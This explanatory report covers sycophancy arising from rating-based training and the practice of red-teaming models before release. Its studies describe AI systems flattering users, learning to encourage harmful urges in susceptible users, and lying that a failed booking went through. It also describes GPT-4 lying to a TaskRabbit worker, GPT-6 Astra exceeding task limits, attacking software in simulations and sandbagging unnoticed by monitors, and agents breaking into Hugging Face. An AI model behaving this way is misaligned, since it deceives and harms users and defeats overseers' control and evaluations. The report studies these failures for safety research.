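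Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may prefer answers that seem supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, and that others may share the user's mistaken belief. If raters do share users' mistakes, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce a more biased reward than independent raters would. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture. If it is right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially risky source of reward, because they come from the person who asked the question.

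### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

Researchers suspected that raters rewarded agreement well before the GPT-4o update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five commented more positively on a poem, argument or mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it, and more negatively if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user suggested a wrong answer, even while admitting to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

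To see whether ratings might be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

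Optimising answers against the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. With best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers, it became less likely to repeat mistakes or to adopt a wrong answer. Answers were less sycophantic still when the researchers added a simple request for truthfulness to the start of every conversation the reward model scored. The reward model could evidently distinguish truth from flattery better than its usual scores suggested.

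Another of their experiments shows that the quality of the writing matters. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they chose the best of 4,096 drafts to get a persuasive answer endorsing it. The Claude 2 reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the agreeing answer if the correction explained why the user was wrong, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake, but they also could not look anything up. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a dislike of curt corrections, which developers could address by training chatbots to explain themselves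 better.

Early studies also tended to treat any agreement with the user as suspicious, even though the user may well be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate how far each answer agreed with it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks totaling 398 examples, the grader's verdicts on unwarranted agreement matched human judges' about 92% of the time.

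They applied this to three collections of human judgements: Anthropic's data from paid raters; votes from Chatbot Arena, an open website where users choose between answers from two models; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

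| | Anthropic's paid raters | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

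The preference for agreement is modest overall, and much of it occurs where agreement is warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. When a user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid, Anthropic's raters hardly favoured agreement, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured pushing back.

The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying. Its voters are ordinary users, so of the three groups they most resemble the people who click ChatGPT's thumbs, and they favoured agreement most strongly on the kind of claim where someone seeking personal advice might need to hear that they are wrong. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8% when the stakes were low to 16.3% when they were high, while among Anthropic's raters it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. The three groups saw different conversations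 and had different instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating as a user.

A modest preference for agreement can also have large effects once a developer optimises for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when raters rightly reward agreement with valid claims, a model may still learn that agreement in general is rewarded.

### Sycophancy before the ratings

If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, it should increase sharply when developers start training on them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had published versions from every stage of training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and then preference training with DPO or a similar method.

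Three tests measured sycophancy: how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it sided with an opinion the user had expressed, and how often it validated people who described personal dilemmas or avoided challenging them. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
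| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Validating people | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

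Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on example answers had a much larger effect on the tests of opinions and personal advice. It made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer, but they all still did so about half the time or more.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The fine-tuning data was much larger than the preference data, and in every model the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were for fine-tuning. They concluded that developers' choice of examples may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do. They acknowledged that this measure is only suggestive, since a dataset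 can activate the pattern without causing the behaviour.

The results fit with an observation by Sharma and colleagues in 2023. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. But they added that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, and the sycophancy remained. Ratings can therefore be at fault for failing to remove sycophancy as well as for creating it.

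The findings are less informative about GPT-4o because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas OpenAI had added users' clicks to the rewards in reinforcement learning. The effects of fine-tuning and ratings are also hard to separate completely, because developers often use answers from existing chatbots as examples. If those chatbots had learned flattery from ratings, a new model could learn it from their answers without being trained on any ratings.

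Replacing human raters with a model would not necessarily solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues see the bias in human ratings as a reason to use other kinds of feedback, such as explicit rules or supervision by models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of having an AI judge grade answers by how well they express values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced unwarranted agreement about 3 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. The effect was small, even with values selected to produce it, but it shows that a developer can introduce sycophancy through a rubric that sounds benign.

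### What flattery does to people

Flattery is more than a minor fault because people don't reliably see through it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattery changed how people judged their own behaviour.

The researchers first measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the chatbots did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the chatbots took the poster's side 51% of the time. It is hard to explain so large a difference by culture alone, although the forum's verdicts can be wrong and voters on one American website have their own norms.

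Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had prepared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of the chatbot, and the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

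After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. They hardly changed when participants thought a human had written the reply, or when its style was neutral and machine-like instead of warm, so making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably not help much.

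An exploratory analysis in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests one reason. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view. Participants had no easy way to notice what was missing.

According to the preprint, participants also rated the misleading chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The conversations that made people less willing to make amends also raised the score that a developer would have recorded. Because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, this demonstrates the problem with ratings more directly than an analysis of old comparisons does.

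The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards. They did not track whether anyone apologised, or whether people still trusted the chatbot after seeing how the conflict turned out.

### Learning whom to flatter

A chatbot can also learn to treat users differently depending on how they are likely to rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used a method called KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model playing the user.

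In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot supported it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. They gave poor ratings when told about the failure, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through.

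The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of influence, and had the rest give good ratings for sound advice. Each user came with a short description, which for the susceptible ones suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the others appropriate advice. The result was similar when no user was described as gullible.

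A developer would find this behaviour very hard to detect from averages. In an A/B test, almost all users would get good advice, and the susceptible ones would give high ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect it either, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New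 York in such weather.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful advice, so it can't show how many real people would do so. It does show that a model can learn to give such advice even if few users reward it, provided the model can find clues about who those users are. Commercial chatbots that remember past conversations have many such clues. Training on paid raters' judgments is somewhat safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

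### Current models

Cheng and colleagues studied chatbots including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, so their figures may not describe the most recent ones. Some newer measurements suggest improvement. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on an automated audit, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review that reproduces these figures, notes that they come without confidence bounds, so the difference could be noise. The audit also counts only excessive praise, agreement or contrition that nobody prompted, so a model could score well and still give in when a user argues.

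Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that information about the user still makes chatbots more likely to agree when they shouldn't. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree with a doubtful claim. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even if that person was not the user. A long analytical text on an unrelated subject slightly reduced it, so the extra length did not cause the increases.

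In 2025, OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The profile experiment provides some evidence that it does, though the researchers designed the messages to provoke agreement, so the increase could be smaller in ordinary conversations. The result also means that a chatbot may flatter people more as it collects information about them, even without further training on their ratings.

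### Would better weighting be enough?

After its failed update, OpenAI still considered users' ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its view, the mistake was to give short-term reactions too much weight, and the remedy is to give them less and pay more attention to how satisfied people are over time.

There is a good case for this. In the invented example above, the chatbot still corrects the user 93% of the time when clicks have a weight of 0.1. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a small weight also harmed helpfulness less than a large one. Users may also enjoy a flattering answer but object to a chatbot that habitually flatters them. They helped alert OpenAI to the problem, and the company reviewed their feedback over the weekend after the launch. By Sunday it had reached the opposite conclusion from the one the A/B test suggested.

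But thumbs-down clicks can be accurate overall and still be mostly wrong in conversations where the user holds a false belief. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 clicks mark real faults and the other 100 come from users who did not want to hear an accurate correction. If only 50 of the real faults occurred in conversations where the user held a false belief, then 100 of the 150 clicks in those conversations, or two-thirds, penalized the chatbot for being correct. Giving clicks less weight in training would reduce the harm but would not make them more accurate. A developer could learn more from the same clicks by having someone investigate the answers that received them, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 using answers that users had flagged as untrue.

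Another option is to penalise unwarranted agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing it:

penalty = β × log(average exp(r/β) of agreeing answers / average exp(r/β) of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with a few charming answers, where β = 0.5 raised agreement from 50% to 70%, the developer would subtract about 0.43 from the score of every agreeing answer to bring agreement back to 50%. The ranking among the agreeing answers stays the same, so the chatbot keeps whatever else it has learned from the ratings.

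Shapira and colleagues have proved that this is the minimal correction but have not trained a chatbot with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Both approaches need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a mistaken user, and a chatbot under heavy optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also only returns the chatbot to its starting level of sycophancy. That level was already high in the models Yang and colleagues tested, so a developer would also have to clean up the example answers used for fine-tuning.

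Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers use more representative groups of raters and check that the data contains enough cases in which users are wrong and the better answer contradicts them. Independent raters would also help if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts is correct.

Longer-term measures are harder to assess because OpenAI has not explained how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Rewarding return visits could also reinforce sycophancy, though more slowly, since Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. It would be more informative to ask people weeks later whether they had acted on the advice and how things had turned out, although someone who never apologised to a friend may not know what an apology would have achieved.

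## What do outside experts do before a model is released?

Outside experts can tell a developer what is wrong with a model, but the developer decides what to fix and whether to release it. Testing by these experts has repeatedly uncovered dangerous behaviour, but there is much less evidence that they can stop a launch.

### The testing of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. It approached people who worked on chemistry, biological risks, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, AI alignment, online safety, economics, law, education, healthcare and how people interact with computers. It chose these fields partly because earlier models had caused problems in them, and partly because users were becoming interested in using chatbots there.

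OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had experts probe them, and adjusted its plans based on what they found. The experts used early versions of the model, including one that could follow instructions but had few safeguards, as well as versions whose safeguards were still being developed. This let them show OpenAI what the model could do before it was trained to refuse and how well the refusals worked.

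For *OpenAI's red team* (2023), an article in the Financial Times, Madhumita Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of these experts. The testers each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At 10 to 40 hours each, 50 experts would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or roughly 40 to 150 hours per field. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours in a year.

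Some testers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to people without scientific training. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 this way.

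The published accounts of the chemistry tests differ. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent and, with added tools, to find somewhere that could make it. OpenAI reported that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. In OpenAI's milder example, a tester used GPT-4 and several tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with dangerous compounds. The accounts may be compatible, since suggesting a compound is much easier than designing one that works.

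Security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was more useful for drafting deceptive emails when the tester supplied background information about the target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. But ARC could not give it extra training for the task, and did not test the final version,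 which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

Other testers looked for bias. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, got prejudiced answers about particular groups. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University tried hard to make the model recommend conversion therapy, but it kept refusing.

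Many of the people Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had tested GPT-4 rigorously, and those working on security said its answers became considerably safer over the months. Their main worry was what would happen once OpenAI connected the model to outside services. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, argued that testing had to continue after launch because systems behave differently in real use. She wanted a public record of incidents, like those for consumer fraud. OpenAI replied that it had tested the connections to outside services before launching them and would keep updating the model.

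### How a developer organises the work

OpenAI has used outside testers for major releases since DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these tests.

Staff usually make the initial choice of what to test, because they have seen the model's early results. For each area, they try to specify what could go wrong, whom it would harm and who or what would cause it, and then look for suitable testers. For GPT-4 they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act by itself, while for DALL-E 3 they were more concerned about misleading images and bias. Outside testers can then suggest areas the staff overlooked.

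The developer also has to decide which version of the model to provide, and each choice has a cost.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model may be capable of, in time to influence later training | It is hard to use, may not show the model's full abilities, and is less safe than the product will be |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether refusals work, and what later training has added | It is still less safe than the product will be |
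| Nearly finished model with its surrounding safeguards | Whether the defences work together | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the product will have |
| Released product | How the whole system holds up | Users already have it |

Testers looking for unknown risks may get open-ended instructions. More structured tests specify the area to examine, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for reporting findings. Testers can work through an ordinary chat window, which shows them what users will see, or through an API, which lets their software run large numbers of prompts. OpenAI also has a screen that displays several answers side by side, with questions for the tester to fill in.

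Testers typically record the prompt and the answer, the kind of risk, how serious they think it is and why. The developer's staff then check each example against the company's policies. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that its voice mode occasionally imitated the user's own voice. This created a risk of fraud, and it was also not how OpenAI wanted the product to work. If the developer and its testers disagree about what counts as a fault, the developer decides.

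Expert testing is slow and expensive, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning the findings into tests that staff can repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on those that people had used to find gaps in the safeguards. An automatic classifier then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the requests that broke the rules. OpenAI can rerun such a test cheaply on later versions, but it will mostly detect variations on known problems.

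### Experts and crowdworkers

A developer can instead ask many non-specialists to attack a model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, did this at Anthropic with 324 crowdworkers in the US. The workers chose their own topics and tried to get offensive or harmful replies from a chatbot, usually over one to four turns. They made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% of them successful.

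The workers did not know which of several models they were attacking. Some models had only examples of good behaviour to imitate. These examples made little difference against people who could adapt their approach, although they had seemed to make models much less toxic in earlier tests with fixed prompts. Larger models trained with RLHF produced less harmful replies according to a reward model, but the same reward model had been used to train them. The workers' own ratings showed no clear improvement with size. Best-of-16 was the hardest version to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was largely because it gave evasive replies.

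| | GPT-4's outside experts | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Over 50 | 324 |
| Amount of work | 10 to 40 hours each | 38,961 conversations, about 80% of them from some 50 people |
| Pay | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour |
| What they found | Help with weapons research and phishing, errors in Farsi, bias | Mostly discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and advice on lying or cheating |
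| What they could miss | Risks outside their own backgrounds | Risks that take expertise to provoke or recognise |

The crowdworkers produced far more examples, but some who asked for bomb-making or drug-making instructions may not have known whether the answers would work. None asked for malicious code, even though the models had learned some programming. Some workers reused one template with different words, probably because most were paid by the task. When Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the collection.

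Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether people agree on what counts as a successful attack. Three reviewers each judged a sample of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with one another and with the original attacker's using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On a five-point scale, kappa for all four judges was 0.32. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

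Suppose every judge considers 35% of attacks successful. Two people judging at random would then agree 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 means that the judges close 49% of the gap between this and perfect agreement, so they would agree on about 77% of attacks. The remaining disagreement makes it hard to say exactly how often a model fails. Some of it may reflect different standards of harm, and some may come from people not knowing enough to judge.

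### Who tests models in 2026

Automated attackers now do much of the repetitive work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used models to generate adversarial prompts and adapt their approach over several turns. Half the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacker not used in training, which makes the results more independent. In the company's internal tests, Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material 99.79% of the time, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of succeeding, 500 attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

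Outside organisations add specialist skills and a check on the developer's own measurements. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, on further tests of how Astra handles hidden instructions. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

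Government institutes also test models. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a single technique that made GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, answer every prohibited cybersecurity question they tried, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI supplied the questions, so the institute was testing the model's safeguards against the company's own definition of misuse.

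AISI's tests of Astra were less reassuring than OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account, reports that AISI found Astra still exceeded those limits in a minority of cases, even when the instructions stated them explicitly. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off attacked software that other systems depended on in 29.2% of simulated runs, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater tendency to overstep.

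Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately perform badly in a test without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but outside testers with only brief access would have difficulty finding out whether it does.

The developer also controls who gets access. In September 2025, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public and internal security information. Their findings led it to change its defences. A year later, it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing in the UK, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI can still find problems in a model it receives later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. The decision also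 concerned a product for general use, because Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released with extra safeguards, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

On 12 September 2026, less than two weeks after that release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators within it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training, and so avoid ARC's problem of testing versions that differ from the final one. But their independence would be in question, like that of other testers, if the company could choose them, restrict what they published or end their access. They would also be unable to delay a release unless the company agreed.

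### Can testers' doubts stop a launch?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Anthropic's early models. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold its model. This may understate testers' influence, because the study relied on public reports, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to report on its testing. Developers mainly responded by strengthening safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing DALL-E 2, when testers found a way to get sexually explicit images.

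Advice to wait has had less visible effect. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI companies, because a race could lead the companies to neglect safety. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release another six months would help slow the race, and that a quieter announcement would too. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, released the model in March 2023.

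OpenAI more clearly overrode its testers in April 2025, when it launched the failed GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. In September 2026, by contrast, it reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI may have become more willing to act on bad results, but it also had more specific evidence in 2026. The tests that year had identified a particular fault with potentially severe consequences, whereas the testers in 2025 had only vague misgivings to set against favourable A/B results. OpenAI had also been warned in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The testing organisation METR described the break-in in August. OpenAI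 responded with stricter controls, including alignment tests that could block even internal use of a model.

These decisions also provide little evidence about outsiders' influence. Reuters described the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra as internal, so the case shows that a test result can stop a launch, but not that an outside expert can. Feffer and colleagues point out that internal testers may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, while external testers may be more willing to do so but often lack the power to enforce their recommendation.

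### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They still see value in the testing, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team also acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

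The shortage of time affects which risks people find as well as how many. Crowdworkers in the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to subjects where it was easy to get a harmful answer. Risks that took longer to investigate could go untested. Experts usually had more time, but even thorough testing covers only the versions available at the time. Ahmad and colleagues accept that an update may remove risks that testers found or introduce new ones. Their answer is to combine expert testing with repeatable tests and automated attacks, so that experts can concentrate on what those methods handle badly.

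Small samples also make it hard to rule out rare failures. Suppose testers try 5,000 prompts, randomly sampled from what users will ask, and none produces a dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At ten million requests a day, that would mean 6,000 dangerous answers. Good testers look for weak points instead of sampling at random. They therefore find faults faster than this calculation suggests, but their results cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a fault.

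Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the work. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Only one developer, Anthropic, released the full set of attacks, which were crowdworkers' conversations with its models. Developers can reasonably argue that a published attack may help someone misuse the model before a fix is ready. Ganguli and colleagues, who published theirs, noted that companies may also want to avoid embarrassment. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers could at least disclose what the testing cost and which important risks nobody had examined, since neither would help an attacker much.

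Developers also choose most of their own testers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that using independent experts reduces real and perceived conflicts of interest, but acknowledge that early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business. Testers who hope to be invited again may be reluctant to criticise the company publicly, although several of GPT-4's testers did speak openly to Murgia. Government institutes have less reason to worry about future work, but they can still lose access, as the example of Mythos 5.1 shows.

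Perhaps the hardest problem is that there is no agreed standard for passing. Feffer and colleagues propose that developers state before testing how much risk they will accept, and afterwards who is responsible for fixing each fault. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company. OpenAI sets its own thresholds, but crossing one does not necessarily stop a release. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) gives the Critical rating as a reason for them.

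## How do experts' findings change the model?

When a tester reports a fault, a developer can train the model differently or change the system around it. For example, a tester checking GPT-4's chemistry knowledge gave an early version a prompt about a supposed new way to make a dangerous chemical at home, and the model supplied the steps. OpenAI then collected more data on refusing such requests and retrained the model. The launch version refused the same prompt.

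| Response to a finding | Example | Does it alter the model? |
|---|---|---|
| New training examples | Clinicians write ideal replies to people in distress | Yes |
| A rubric for an automated grader | A classifier labels GPT-4's refusals | Yes, if the developer turns the grade into a reward; no, if the grade is only a test result |
| A safeguard outside the model | Software blocks an answer or passes the conversation to a safer model | No |
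| A written rule | OpenAI adds a principle to its Model Spec | Only if the developer then trains the model to follow it |
| A delayed release | OpenAI reportedly shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No, but it leaves time for other changes |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its ability to answer them. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it warned that the model's underlying capabilities, including the ability to produce harmful content, remained latent. People could still bring them out with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. That is a good reason to keep filters outside the model even after retraining it.

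### Rewarding the right refusal

RLHF had left early versions of GPT-4 with two opposite faults. They sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and they sometimes refused harmless requests. When someone asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI's main remedy was an extra source of reward that it called a rule-based reward model. This was simply GPT-4 acting as a classifier, following a rubric that people had written. It worked as follows:

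1. OpenAI chose a prompt and used classifiers and human reviewers to establish what kind of request it was. It therefore knew in advance whether GPT-4 ought to refuse.
2. The version of GPT-4 in training wrote an answer.
3. The classifier received the answer, the rubric and, in some cases, the prompt.
4. The rubric asked whether the answer refused, gave reasons or contained harmful content. The classifier then chose a label from a list, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a harmless answer.
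5. The label became a reward. If the request was harmful, GPT-4 earned the reward by refusing. If it was harmless, GPT-4 earned the reward by answering.

These rubrics could be very specific. One that OpenAI published had a label for refusals that contained only an apology beginning with "I" and a statement of inability. A refusal that used the word "we" or gave a reason needed a different label.

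Training still used the ordinary reward model, which could conflict with the rubric, for example by scoring a long lecture above a plain refusal. OpenAI gave the rubric's reward enough weight to override such unwanted preferences and rewrote some of the reward model's conflicting training data.

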